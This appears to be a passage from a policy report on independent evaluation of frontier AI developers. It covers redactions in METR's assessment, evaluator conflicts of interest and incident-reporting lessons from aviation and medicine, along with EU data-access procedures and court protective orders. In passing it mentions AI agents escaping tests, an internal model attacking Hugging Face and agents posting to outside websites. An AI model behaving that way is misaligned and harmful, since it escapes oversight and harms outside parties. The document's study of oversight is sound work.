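According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is plausible, because a rival would learn a great deal from evidence about what speeds up or slows down AI research. Readers would need the same evidence to judge how soon the risk might grow.

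METR handled the redactions well. It disclosed them at the top of the report and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide. METR stated its main conclusions about risk freely, but readers could not follow much of the reasoning behind them, so editorial control does not guarantee a report that outsiders can check.

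METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. The case for a single trusted reader is weakest for evidence like this. It hardly matters which competent outsider reads a file that plainly shows a safeguard failed, but if experts could reasonably disagree about the file, the public hears only one team's view. A second team with the same access would help, even if neither could publish the evidence, because the public would at least learn whether the two teams agreed.

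According to METR, Anthropic could redact "any non-public information" from the two documents, far more than the narrow categories it had announced on October 15. METR had been working on the assessment for months, so an older agreement may still have applied. METR's next reports should show whether the narrower redaction right makes a difference.

### Can an evaluator be independent of a company it depends on?

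Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. Rumman Chowdhury, who leads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up in return for privileged access, whether or not anyone tells them so.

METR tries to protect its independence partly by avoiding the most familiar threat to an auditor's independence, which is being paid by the client. It is funded by donations and a small contract with the EU's AI Office, has never accepted funding from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It also has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflict it cannot remove.

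But METR has disclosed pressures that the rules do not remove. It has acknowledged that its access to unreleased models and its free use of AI companies' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with those companies. It shares a research centre with some AI companies' staff, and people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with such staff. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood acknowledged that fear of deterring future invitations had influenced some of their judgement calls. Readers can tell from a general admission like this which way a report may be biased, but not by how much.

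An evaluator who sincerely believes that outside access prevents disasters has a good reason to soften today's report to protect future access, including other evaluators' access. This last pressure does not depend on greed or friendship, so guaranteed funding would not remove it. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for frontier developers to pay into a common fund for independent assessments. With such a fund, no evaluator would rely on one developer's money, but each developer would still decide whom to let in.

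METR's record is some evidence that criticism does not end access. In May it published the review that found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and in October Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and access close to an employee's. However, in both of its reviews of the sections on automated research, METR agreed with Anthropic about the overall level of risk, so neither review shows what would happen if an evaluator concluded that a model was too dangerous to keep using. Anthropic had also publicly committed to outside evaluation, so shutting out METR would have embarrassed the company. A company that had made no such promise could more easily stop inviting an evaluator it disliked.

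Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak, METR's main contact at the company. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had blamed how he communicated with METR, while OpenAI said publicly that the three had broken its policies on sensitive information.

The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because Korbak could have shared something that he thought METR needed and that OpenAI thought he had no authority to share. Nothing public shows whether that happened. A written rule, agreed in advance, about what staff may tell an embedded evaluator would prevent such misunderstandings and make it harder for a company to use one as a pretext. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. On October 14 METR proposed that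 all developers allow private interviews with staff. The forum's letter also calls for candid one-on-one conversations, but its clause on retaliation protects only the evaluators, not the employees who talk to them.

### What AEF-1 counts as a conflict

Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of the forum, thinks its standard would approve evaluators whom other fields would consider compromised. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a hypothetical brother and sister who found an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his sister his shares, leaves, and starts an evaluation organisation funded by their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, the sister offers him a job at four times his salary. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question on AEF-1's checklist would reveal any of this.

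The checklist question on employment covers only evaluation staff who work for the developer or its direct competitors during the evaluation. It misses people who have just left a developer or hope to join one. By comparison, the journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. In one of Bak-Coleman's examples, METR's November assessment of Anthropic, an evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, but METR could still correctly answer "No" to the checklist question.

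The example reflects worse on the standard than on METR. Bak-Coleman's evidence for the job talks comes from the disclosure section of METR's report, so METR told readers about a conflict that the question did not cover. AEF-1 also has a general clause that requires evaluators to clearly disclose relevant conflicts of interest, and a job offer is surely one. But an evaluator with something to hide would answer the specific questions truthfully and interpret the general clause narrowly. The forum could easily fix this by adding questions about recent employment, current job talks and relatives.

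Disclosure also doesn't settle whether the person should have worked on the evaluation. METR told NPR that its policy balances "required skills and potential bias". Robin Bloomfield, who co-founded the British safety consultancy Adelard, defended tolerating some past ties because people with the necessary expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers. His argument supports accepting evaluators who have worked in the industry, but it is a poor reason to keep someone on a team while they negotiate for a job with the company they are judging, because a different expert could take over or the talks could wait.

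Bak-Coleman's second complaint is that AEF-1 forbids a developer to control its own evaluator but does not expressly forbid a competitor to do so. In November 2026 OpenAI named the interpretability company Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors, although Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would still allow Goodfire to carry out the assessment. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Still, OpenAI has an obvious reason to worry about its secrets, and readers of a harsh report might wonder whether Anthropic's investment had affected its tone. Two American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. A member with ties to a competing company can discuss the relevant recommendations but cannot vote on them.

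He also argues that AEF-1 cannot address evaluators' hope of being invited back. He is right, and more questions would not help, because METR and Redwood disclosed this pressure in August and it still affected their report.

Standing access would help more than disclosure. If the parties agree on terms in advance, as Charnock and colleagues recommend, the developer does not decide after each bad report or incident whether to let the evaluator in. Their proposal would also require the developer to give reasons for refusing any request for information. The pressure would then come mainly when the contract was up for renewal.

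Kokotajlo wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Illinois's frontier AI law partly does this by requiring large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's safety requirements. A developer that dislikes one auditor's findings can't stop the audits, but it can look for a more agreeable auditor the following year. To prevent that, someone other than the developer would have to choose the auditor.

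### What the White House Accord requires

In late September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Independent evaluation is one of four safety measures in the one-page document, according to Reuters. Each of the six companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess its safety practices.

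The Accord is voluntary, though President Trump has called it "morally binding". It does not specify what makes a reviewer independent, which records the reviewer may read, who controls publication or who settles disputes over redactions. Its phrase "auditor or evaluator" covers two different jobs. An auditor might only check that a company follows its own written procedures, while an evaluator might test whether those procedures stop a model from escaping. Under the pledge as worded, a company could bring in METR on the terms METR got from Anthropic, or hire a consultancy that can publish nothing without the company's approval.

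## Whether publicity discourages reporting

Lawmakers who exempt incident reports from public-records laws predict that people will file fewer reports, and leave more out of them, if others can publish the reports or use them against whoever filed them. Developers that want a say over what evaluators publish often rely on the same prediction. On this view, everyone is worse off because problems go unreported and therefore unfixed.

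The prediction that publicity discourages reporting combines fear of publicity, which can embarrass the reporter or help a competitor, with fear of punishment, such as a lost licence, a fine or a lawsuit. A rule can remove either fear without removing the other, and much of the evidence usually cited against publicity is about punishment.

The effect of publicity also depends on who is reporting. An engineer who admits a mistake risks their career. A company that reports voluntarily can stop, while one that must report by law can still interpret the law narrowly, write vague reports or keep fewer records. Findings from a study of pilots may therefore apply well to engineers but very little to companies with a legal duty to report.

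### Pilots and the FAA

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes the rules for flying and punishes people who break them. In its *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968), the agency said that many near collisions might be going unreported because the people involved feared enforcement. It promised to take no action against anyone involved in a reported near collision, and to keep the report from the public if the reporter asked.

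*The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) says that reports fell dramatically after the FAA withdrew this immunity, but gives no figures. It also says the immunity ended after about a year, but the FAA's own chronology, quoted in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2007), shows that it lasted four years, until the end of 1971.

In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people. *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* reports that investigators found that another airline's crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction six weeks earlier and barely missed the mountain. The other airline had warned only its own pilots. The FAA responded with a new reporting programme in 1975, but it received no reports, according to General Aviation News (2012).

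In 1976 the FAA handed the collection of pilots' reports to NASA, which cannot take away a pilot's licence. NASA received 1,464 reports in the first quarter. Eisenbraun's article puts the increase at about tenfold, which can't be right if the FAA had received none, but reporting clearly rose. The article also suggests that the FAA had already offered to waive discipline in 1975. If so, the offer achieved little as long as pilots had to report their mistakes to the agency that punished them.

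NASA's analysts can phone the person who filed a report for more details before removing anything that identifies that person. In the early years, they also destroyed the original report after 45 days. Anyone can search the reporters' own accounts, without identifying details, in NASA's *ASRS Database Online*. Pilots and others now file more than 10,000 reports a month, according to NASA's *CALLBACK*. Publication evidently doesn't deter people who trust that nobody can trace a report to them.

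Immunity can hinder enforcement, however. In 1979 Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, complained that it had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in two years, during which the agency completed 324. One airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file a report whenever they might have come close to a violation. Bond wanted to keep reports anonymous but end the immunity. Critics replied that the FAA's own delays and procedures had caused many of the failed cases, and that only about 3% of reports concerned enforcement matters.

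A compromise limited immunity to the person who filed the report, whereas one report had previously protected everyone involved in an incident. Filers whom the FAA had already found in violation did not qualify. For those who did, the FAA could still record the new violation but would not impose a penalty. NASA was receiving about 5,500 reports a year at the time and now receives more than 20 times as many. More flying and greater awareness probably explain part of the growth, but the narrower immunity clearly did not ruin the reporting system.

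Prosecution can discourage reporting, as the loss of immunity can. In 1998 a Delta airliner had to abandon its take-off in Amsterdam because a Boeing 747 was being towed across the runway. Prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers. The court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Julian Moxon reported in *Flight International* that the case led to a 50% fall in controllers' incident reports. This is evidence about the fear of prosecution rather than publicity, since nothing in the account suggests that anyone had published the controllers' reports.

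### Denmark opens its files

The best test of whether publicity discourages reporting comes from Denmark. In 1997 the country's freedom of information law forced the aviation regulator to reveal the contents of incident reports. Airlines objected, and accident investigators stopped giving the regulator supplementary information. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to Christensen (2007) in *Learning from Incidents*.

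A fall that large is hard to dismiss, but the comparison covers only two years in one country and has no control group. Christensen was also an official at the regulator, which wanted confidentiality restored. Publicity may have increased the fear of punishment, because the law did not yet protect reporters from prosecution and prosecutors could read the published reports.

A new law that took effect in August 2001 made reporting compulsory, made it illegal for the authorities to disclose reports, and protected reporters from prosecution. Flight reports then rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). Nobody can tell how much of the increase came from each change, and part of it may have been a recovery from an earlier fall. If reports had stayed at half their 1996 level until the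 law changed, a 75% rise would have brought them to only about 88% of that level.

According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), people who report incidents must file within 72 hours to receive immunity, which does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. The public gets an anonymised annual report. The regulator has used the reports it receives to find that aircraft straying onto runways were mainly flown by leisure pilots at one airport. After a safety campaign, reported cases in private aviation fell from 52 in 2003 to nine in 2006.

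The EU later adopted a similar approach in *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which requires aviation staff to report certain events and restricts the use of their reports to safety purposes. In a review five years after it came into force, the European Commission credited it with increasing the number and completeness of reports. But the EU had required reporting since 2003, and its central database already held 953,633 reports at the end of 2014, according to EASA's *Annual Safety Review 2014*. The Commission also found that 11 member states had failed to name the body meant to protect reporters. Comparing reporting rates in those countries with rates elsewhere would help show how much the protection matters.

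In the United States, however, reports of wildlife strikes kept rising after the FAA published its database of them. In 2009, after geese brought down an airliner on the Hudson River, the FAA proposed to keep the database secret. It argued that publication would discourage reporting, but later gave up the plan. Wei and Heim cite a 2015 study estimating that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft were being reported to the FAA. The crash probably encouraged people to report. Hitting a bird is also seldom anyone's fault, and publicity may do little to discourage reporting when the reporter has nothing to be ashamed of.

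### Private near misses and public accidents

Aviation has both confidential reporting and published investigations. If a report to NASA describes an accident, NASA passes it, with the reporter's name, to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and publishes its findings. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department.

The NTSB cannot punish anyone. Wei and Heim note that it lets outside parties join its investigations, and that companies do so partly to get access to the information. The public can read the board's conclusions about why an aircraft crashed, but US law keeps its accident reports out of lawsuits for damages. Litigants can still use its investigators' factual findings.

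The public loses little from confidentiality under this arrangement, because it mostly covers events that would otherwise have remained unknown, while serious accidents go to investigators who don't need the airline's permission. A developer that cites NASA's system as a reason for keeping all its incident records private is leaving out the separate investigation of serious accidents. The attack on Hugging Face harmed an outside company, so it is more like an accident than a near miss.

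### Hospitals and the courts

Doctors say they fear lawsuits. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected the reports from legal discovery, the process by which each side in a lawsuit obtains the other's evidence. However, the survey measured only what physicians expected to do, and doctors have an interest in being harder to sue.

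Under the US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, hospitals can send analyses of errors to patient safety organisations, and plaintiffs generally can't obtain those analyses. The protection does not cover a patient's medical records, so a hospital cannot hide the basic facts by putting them in a protected report.

Hospitals and patients have fought over documents that seem to fall into both categories. In 2004, Florida's voters gave patients a constitutional right to records of adverse medical incidents. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), the state's Supreme Court ruled that a hospital could not use the federal law to withhold reports that Florida required it to make. If fear of lawsuits strongly discourages reporting, Florida's hospitals should have become less candid than similar hospitals elsewhere. No well-known study has compared the two groups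 before and after the ruling.

People can have reasons not to report problems even when reports are confidential. Wei and Heim found that the fear of reprisals persists even in anonymous systems. Hudson, in *Drawing the Line*, adds that professionals find mistakes embarrassing, and that people don't report problems they think nobody will fix. A study of a petrochemical company found that near-miss reports focused on faulty hardware, while accidents more often involved problems such as poor organisation. Hudson attributes this to staff reporting what they thought management could fix.

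### Companies with a legal duty to report

Since 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving and driver-assistance systems. It publishes the reports, but companies can ask it to withhold the software version, whether the vehicle was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written description of the crash. Waymo generally made its descriptions public. Tesla long withheld its own as confidential business information, so readers could count Tesla's crashes but not learn what happened in them.

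A company can file required reports without being candid. In October 2023, a car operated by the robotaxi company Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA. In 2024, it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. Nobody has shown that Cruise would have been more open if NHTSA had kept the reports secret.

Carmakers behaved similarly before automated driving. Wei and Heim report that when NHTSA's rules on defect documents were unclear, manufacturers denied that defects existed and gave the agency confusing answers. One manufacturer later recalled vehicles for problems it had said were not safety-related.

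Better evidence comes from data breaches. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that where companies had to report breaches to state attorneys general, consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Because attorneys general can punish companies, this is evidence that a punitive system can still make people safer if its definitions are tight.

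Wei and Heim warn that companies that fear lawsuits may still create fewer records. Counting reports would not reveal this, because a company could file every report on time but have little to put in them.

### Would aviation's system work for AI?

The evidence from aviation applies best to a developer's own staff. An engineer who left a test environment connected to the internet is in much the same position as a pilot who misread an altitude.

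It applies less well to companies. US railways copied NASA's system and had NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, because the developers compete fiercely and have almost none of the labour unions that help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes.

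Anonymity is also harder to provide in AI because there are so few developers. Aviation groups would not support NASA's system in 1976 until the FAA removed the names of airlines and the makes and models of aircraft from the database. An AI database could similarly leave out the developer and the model, but other developers would then lose information they need to check their own systems.

Aviation incidents often have witnesses who work for different employers. In Denmark, if a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller is protected only if they report it too, so staying silent is risky. When an AI agent escapes from a test and harms no outsider, every witness may work for the same company, which then has much less reason to fear that somebody else will report first.

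AI also has no equivalent of the NTSB. The research centre CSET has proposed an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents, alongside mandatory, voluntary and public reporting. Without such an agency, a confidential system for AI would hide serious incidents as well as near misses, and the public would learn much less about them than it does about aviation incidents.

California keeps the reports filed under its law confidential, so publicity cannot explain any lack of them. But the attorney general can still read the reports and sue. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on an incident count that the company gave state investigators. Other developers will have noticed this, and it may discourage them from reporting.

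A safe harbour is a promise not to punish those who report or investigate in good faith. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended safe harbours for outside evaluators and clear protection for whistleblowers. A safe harbour for developers' own reports could be broad or narrow. A broad one, like NASA's original system, would stop the state from punishing anyone over a reported incident. A narrow one, closer to what Bond wanted, would stop the state from using the report itself but still let it act on evidence from elsewhere.

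The narrow form of protection seems better for AI companies. Victims and prosecutors could still obtain the logs, so a developer could not escape responsibility for a serious attack by reporting it. The state could also protect only developers that preserve those logs. Individual engineers need more protection, since they have less power and their employer can punish them without going to court. They should keep their jobs if they promptly report an honest mistake, with exceptions like Denmark's for gross negligence and sabotage.

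### What would settle the question

There is no before-and-after study of confidentiality in AI incident reporting. The first American state law requiring such reports took effect only in January 2026. Comparing the states will not help much, because California, New York and Illinois define a reportable incident identically and the same few developers will report to all of them. New York's shorter deadline may affect how quickly reports arrive, but it won't show how publicity affects reporting. For a useful comparison, one state would have to start publishing its reports or offer a safe harbour that the others don't.

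Small numbers also make changes in reporting hard to detect. Denmark's regulator received 3,617 reports in 2002, so a halving would have been obvious. Suppose an AI regulator receives eight reports in the year before a rule change and four in the year after. If the rule had no effect and each of the 12 reports was equally likely to fall in either year, four or fewer would still fall in the second year about 19% of the time. With 40 reports followed by 20, the probability is less than 1%. Regulators would therefore learn much more if they counted near misses as well as catastrophes.

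A fall in reports could also mean there were fewer incidents. To tell the difference, someone needs to find incidents without relying on staff reports. Suppose an embedded evaluator searches a random sample of a developer's logs and finds 50 incidents, 20 of which staff had reported. The reporting rate is about 40%. If it rises to 60% after the developer promises not to punish staff who report, the promise probably helped, even if the total number of reports has fallen because the models now behave better. The evaluator could also compare the reports with the logs to see what staff had left out.

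A developer could run a fairly good trial of this kind by itself. It has many teams, so it could offer the promise to half of them at random and compare reporting rates after six months. Regulators cannot do the same with six companies, but they could introduce a safe harbour for one type of incident at a time and see whether reporting of that type rose more than reporting of other types.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI may provide earlier evidence. OpenAI's staff can flag misbehaving models under a framework the company published in September 2026, two months before the state sued. If an outside evaluator could see how many cases staff flagged and how many OpenAI published before and after November 16, it could check whether the lawsuit had discouraged staff from flagging cases or the company from publishing them.

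## Mediators, regulators and courts

A safe harbour might make developers more willing to share incident records, but they will still refuse some requests. The two sides can then bring in a third party. How much the third party can do depends on which records it can see and whether it can require their disclosure.

A mediator is a neutral person who helps the parties reach an agreement but cannot impose one. A coordinator passes information between people who find a problem and companies that can fix it. The parties can ask a technical expert to answer one question, such as whether a blacked-out passage describes a training method, and agree in advance to accept the answer. An arbitrator is a private judge whose authority usually comes from a contract clause and whose rulings courts normally enforce. Regulators and courts get their powers from the law, so they can act against a developer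 that never agreed to take part.

| | What they can see | What they can impose |
|---|---|---|
| **Mediator** | Whatever each side chooses to show, often in private | Nothing |
| **Coordinator** | Whatever researchers and companies send | Usually nothing, though some set a date for publication |
| **Technical expert** | The records that the parties submit | An answer to one question, if the parties agreed to accept it |
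| **Arbitrator** | Evidence from the parties, including records the arbitrator orders them to produce | A binding decision on the dispute between them |
| **Regulator** | Whatever its statute allows it to demand | Orders and fines, subject to appeal |
| **Court** | Relevant evidence from the parties and often from others | Binding orders, with penalties for disobedience |

A developer may show a mediator documents that it would fight to keep from a court, because the mediator can't use them against it. An outsider can therefore sometimes make more progress with a mediator than with a court, even though the mediator has no power over the developer, but only if the developer has a reason to settle.

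### The EU's procedure for vetted researchers

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) contains the most developed procedure for disputes of this kind. It lets vetted researchers request non-public data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to study "systemic risks", such as threats to elections, public health or children. The European Commission's delegated regulation of July 2025 sets out the steps.

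A researcher first applies through an online portal. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides the application. In 2025, Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, had this role for 15 of the 25 services covered, according to its *Researcher survey report* (2025). Researchers can also apply through the regulator in their own country, which makes an initial assessment and forwards it to the deciding regulator. Applicants must meet the conditions on affiliation, independence and free publication, disclose their funding, show that they can keep the data secure, and justify the amount of data and the period they request, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*.

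Researchers applying for data have to describe records they have never seen. To help them, platforms must publish catalogues of their data. The catalogues need not be complete, and researchers may ask for data that isn't listed. The regulation gives examples of what they could request, including the results of pre-release tests of new features and change logs for content moderation systems.

Within 80 working days, the regulator must either send the platform a "reasoned request" for the data or tell the researcher why it won't. It can take longer if it explains the delay. The request sets the start and end dates of access and its form, such as a copy of the data or a secure environment. The regulator can consult independent experts before deciding, but it does not have to follow their opinions.

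The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes. Under the text of the Act in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, it can ask only by arguing that it does not have the data, or that access would significantly weaken its security or the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It must also propose an alternative. The regulator decides within another 15 days, after considering how likely and how severe the harm is and whether secure access would prevent it. According to the regulation's preamble, commercial considerations may justify changing the form of access but not automatically refusing it. Under these rules, a developer could not remove a passage just by citing intellectual property, as OpenAI did with METR.

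If the platform disagrees with the regulator's decision, it has five working days to ask for mediation. Only the platform can ask, and the regulator can decline. The two have 20 working days from the request to agree on a mediator and begin, and the mediation can last at most 40 working days. The platform pays all the costs. The regulator must tell the researcher about the mediation but can choose whether to invite them. Any party can end the mediation at any time, and the mediator can end it if somebody is not acting in good faith.

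If the mediation succeeds, the regulator takes the agreement into account and changes its request where appropriate. If it fails, the regulator's earlier decision stands. Either side can go to court before, during or after the mediation. A platform that thinks the researcher is entitled to no data at all may have to go to court early, because strict time limits apply to appeals against a reasoned request, according to *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act* by the Irish law firm Matheson.

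If every step took the longest time allowed, mediation would end about 33 weeks after the application, not counting holidays, extensions or lawsuits. That is too slow for a victim who needs to know which passwords to change, but reasonable for a study of how a system behaved over several years.

The design's clear strength is that a platform cannot win by refusing to agree, because the regulator's decision takes effect anyway. Its main weakness is that the researcher, who knows best which data the study can do without, may not take part when the regulator and the platform negotiate over them. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO, 2024), which tested a version of the procedure before the rules were final, recommended involving researchers more in both amendment requests and mediation. It also found that an independent intermediary could speed up vetting.

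### How the first requests have gone

One of the first applications came from two computer scientists and a legal scholar at two Dutch universities. They wanted data from TikTok on how people made money from political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election, including records of reported posts and the platform's internal enforcement guidelines. *If at first you don’t succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) recounts that they applied on October 28, 2025, the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator rejected the application on February 19, 2026, because it failed five of the seven criteria.

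Some of the failures involved paperwork. The team could not prove its members' status as researchers because it had sent documents in a language that the Irish regulator does not accept. It had applied through the Dutch regulator and assumed that Dutch administrative law would apply, but the Dutch assessment was only an opinion and the decision fell under Irish law. Other failures were more substantial. For example, the team did not sufficiently justify the data and time frames it had asked for.

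Two of the three applicants had taken part in an earlier pilot of the procedure, so they knew far more about it than most researchers. Goanta and Iamnitchi, who do not blame the regulator, concluded that an application is a legal proceeding and that a university should involve its lawyers, security staff and data protection officer from the start. A large university can manage that, but a small nonprofit that investigates AI incidents probably can't.

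No regulator had approved an application for non-public data by September 16, 2026, more than ten months after the portal opened. Bruns (2026) reports this in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, citing a talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. Platforms can seek amendments or mediation only after a regulator sends them a request, so nobody had yet tested the mediation rules.

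Researchers have had more success with a separate part of Article 40, under which they apply directly to a platform for data that anyone can see on it. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give the nonprofit Democracy Reporting International access to its public data before Hungary's elections. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) explains that the court recognised a right that researchers can enforce themselves in the country where they are based. The group had lost an earlier case over German elections because it had waited too long to sue.

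The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025. Of that, €40 million was for failures over researchers' access, according to Stravato Emes (2026), in *Why Better Platform Data Won’t Show Regulators What They Need to See*. The Commission found that X accepted only 4.7% of researchers' requests. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, add that the access X did offer was equivalent to a product anyone could buy for $5,000 or more a month. If it took a fine and a lawsuit to get public posts, platforms will probably resist much harder when asked for internal records.

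A successful request doesn't guarantee good data. Stravato Emes cites research that found platforms' tools for researchers leave out about half of what users see on Instagram's Explore feed. Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS* reports that Victor Alamercery, a European Commission official, acknowledged at a meeting in Paris that researchers have to check platforms' data against other sources, such as court documents and transparency reports. METR had the same problem with OpenAI's transcripts, and partly solved it by checking the transcripts against the agents' message board.

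### Does the procedure cover any AI service?

The European Commission announced on August 31, 2026 that it had designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT will be the first AI chatbot under these rules, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. The Commission will supervise it together with the Irish regulator (Erkul Dayanc, 2026, *EU subjects ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox to stricter oversight under Digital Services Act*).

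ChatGPT's DSA designation rests on its search function, which has about 159 million users in the EU. It is unclear how far the designation covers conversations that involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think there is a case that the chat function is a "related system", whose risks OpenAI must also assess. If regulators accept this, a researcher could ask for data on how ChatGPT responds to users in a mental health crisis. If they don't, the researcher might get only data on how it selects and ranks sources.

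Either way, the procedure would probably not have given researchers access to the records of the Hugging Face attack, because the main model involved was internal. A researcher would have to show that such a model contributes to a risk from ChatGPT as a service in the EU. The rules also exclude members of the public who were harmed, and Hugging Face itself, because it is a company with a commercial interest. Even a researcher who submits a strong application for ChatGPT data at the start of January might wait until late April to hear whether the regulator will request the data.

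### Disputes over product data and software flaws

The EU's Data Act covers a different kind of record, the data that connected products generate, such as readings from a car or a factory machine. Since September 2025, it has given people and businesses a right to the data from their own products. If the company that holds the data refuses access or sets unfair terms, the user can go to a dispute settlement body certified by a member state.

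Under the EU Data Act as adopted in 2023, dispute settlement bodies differ from mediation under the Digital Services Act (DSA) in three ways that help the person requesting access. The user can start the process. The body decides within 90 days, though its decision binds the parties only if they both agreed to that beforehand. If the user wins, the company pays the fees and the user's reasonable expenses, while a user who loses does not have to pay the company's costs unless they acted in bad faith.

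Few AI incident records would qualify. If a household robot knocked over its owner, the owner could probably get the robot's speed and position readings. The owner would have more trouble getting the written reasoning of the AI model that controlled the robot, because the Act does not cover information that a company derives from the data with complex proprietary software, and the company would argue that this includes the reasoning. The process is still worth copying, because an affected party with little money could use it without hiring lawyers for years.

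The CERT Coordination Center, part of Carnegie Mellon University, has mediated between researchers and software vendors since 1988. A researcher who finds a flaw can report it to the center, which tells the vendors, helps them agree on a fix and then publishes the flaw. The center can't force a vendor to respond, but it normally publishes 45 days after the initial report whether or not a fix exists, so a vendor that ignores it loses time it could have used to fix the flaw.

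The center accepts reports about any company's systems. Longpre and colleagues studied 12 AI reporting channels, and the center is one of only three that let people report anonymously. They also found that AI researchers were less aware of coordinators like CERT than software security experts were.

CERT's disclosure deadline works because the researcher already has the information and somebody can publish it. Most people who ask for AI incident records don't have the information, and a coordinator can't threaten to publish transcripts that only the developer holds.

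Coordination would suit cases where outsiders have found part of the evidence, as when researchers discovered the posts by OpenAI's agents on the German wiki. A coordinator could have asked every developer to search its logs for the same text, warned the owners of affected websites, and set a date for publication. In the RubyGems case, it could have done this without knowing whose agents were responsible. The developer would keep control of its transcripts, but it would have to respond to evidence that would become public anyway.

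### How courts protect secrets

Courts can make a company produce evidence and still keep most of it from the public. In the United States, they usually do this with a protective order, which limits who may read the documents and how they may use them. A strict order may allow only the other side's outside lawyers and experts to read a file, so a rival could sue a developer without the rival's own engineers seeing the developer's secrets.

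A court can require people to read especially sensitive material on a computer that the company controls. In the *New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI, lawyers for the newspapers searched OpenAI's training data this way. They told the court in November 2024 that OpenAI's engineers had erased their search results from one of the machines, but that they had no reason to think this was deliberate. OpenAI denied that any files were lost and blamed a settings change that the newspapers had requested. Outsiders who work on a developer's system need a way to save their own notes elsewhere, even if they may not copy the underlying data.

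A judge can also appoint a special master, often a retired judge or a lawyer with technical knowledge, to handle part of a case. In a dispute over redactions, the special master could read hundreds of blacked-out passages and recommend which ones to release, and the judge could overrule the recommendations. METR's redaction summary statement addressed similar questions, but METR could not make OpenAI restore a passage, whereas a judge who accepts a special master's recommendation can.

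The order for 20 million ChatGPT conversations in the *Times* case combined several of these protections. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang noted that the sample was a small part of the tens of billions of conversations OpenAI held, that OpenAI would remove identifying details, and that a protective order already restricted who could read the conversations. No single measure would have been enough, because removing names does not reliably hide people's identities and a protective order depends on the recipients keeping the data secure.

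A random sample of 20 million conversations is excellent for measuring how often something happens, but poor for finding a particular event. If one conversation in a million reproduced a newspaper article, the sample would contain about 20 examples. If OpenAI held 40 billion conversations, any given one would have only a 1 in 2,000 chance of being in the sample. Someone investigating a single incident needs a targeted search, and the families in the chatbot-death cases need one person's full history.

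Courts are also slow, and only people with a legal claim can use them. The *Times* sued in December 2023, and the district judge did not uphold the order to hand over the conversations until January 2026. A researcher who wants to know why an agent escaped, but was not harmed by it, usually has no legal claim.

### Can mediation work without a legal right to the data?

People settle when an agreement looks better than what will happen without one. If an outsider has no right to a developer's records, the developer can refuse to share any of them.

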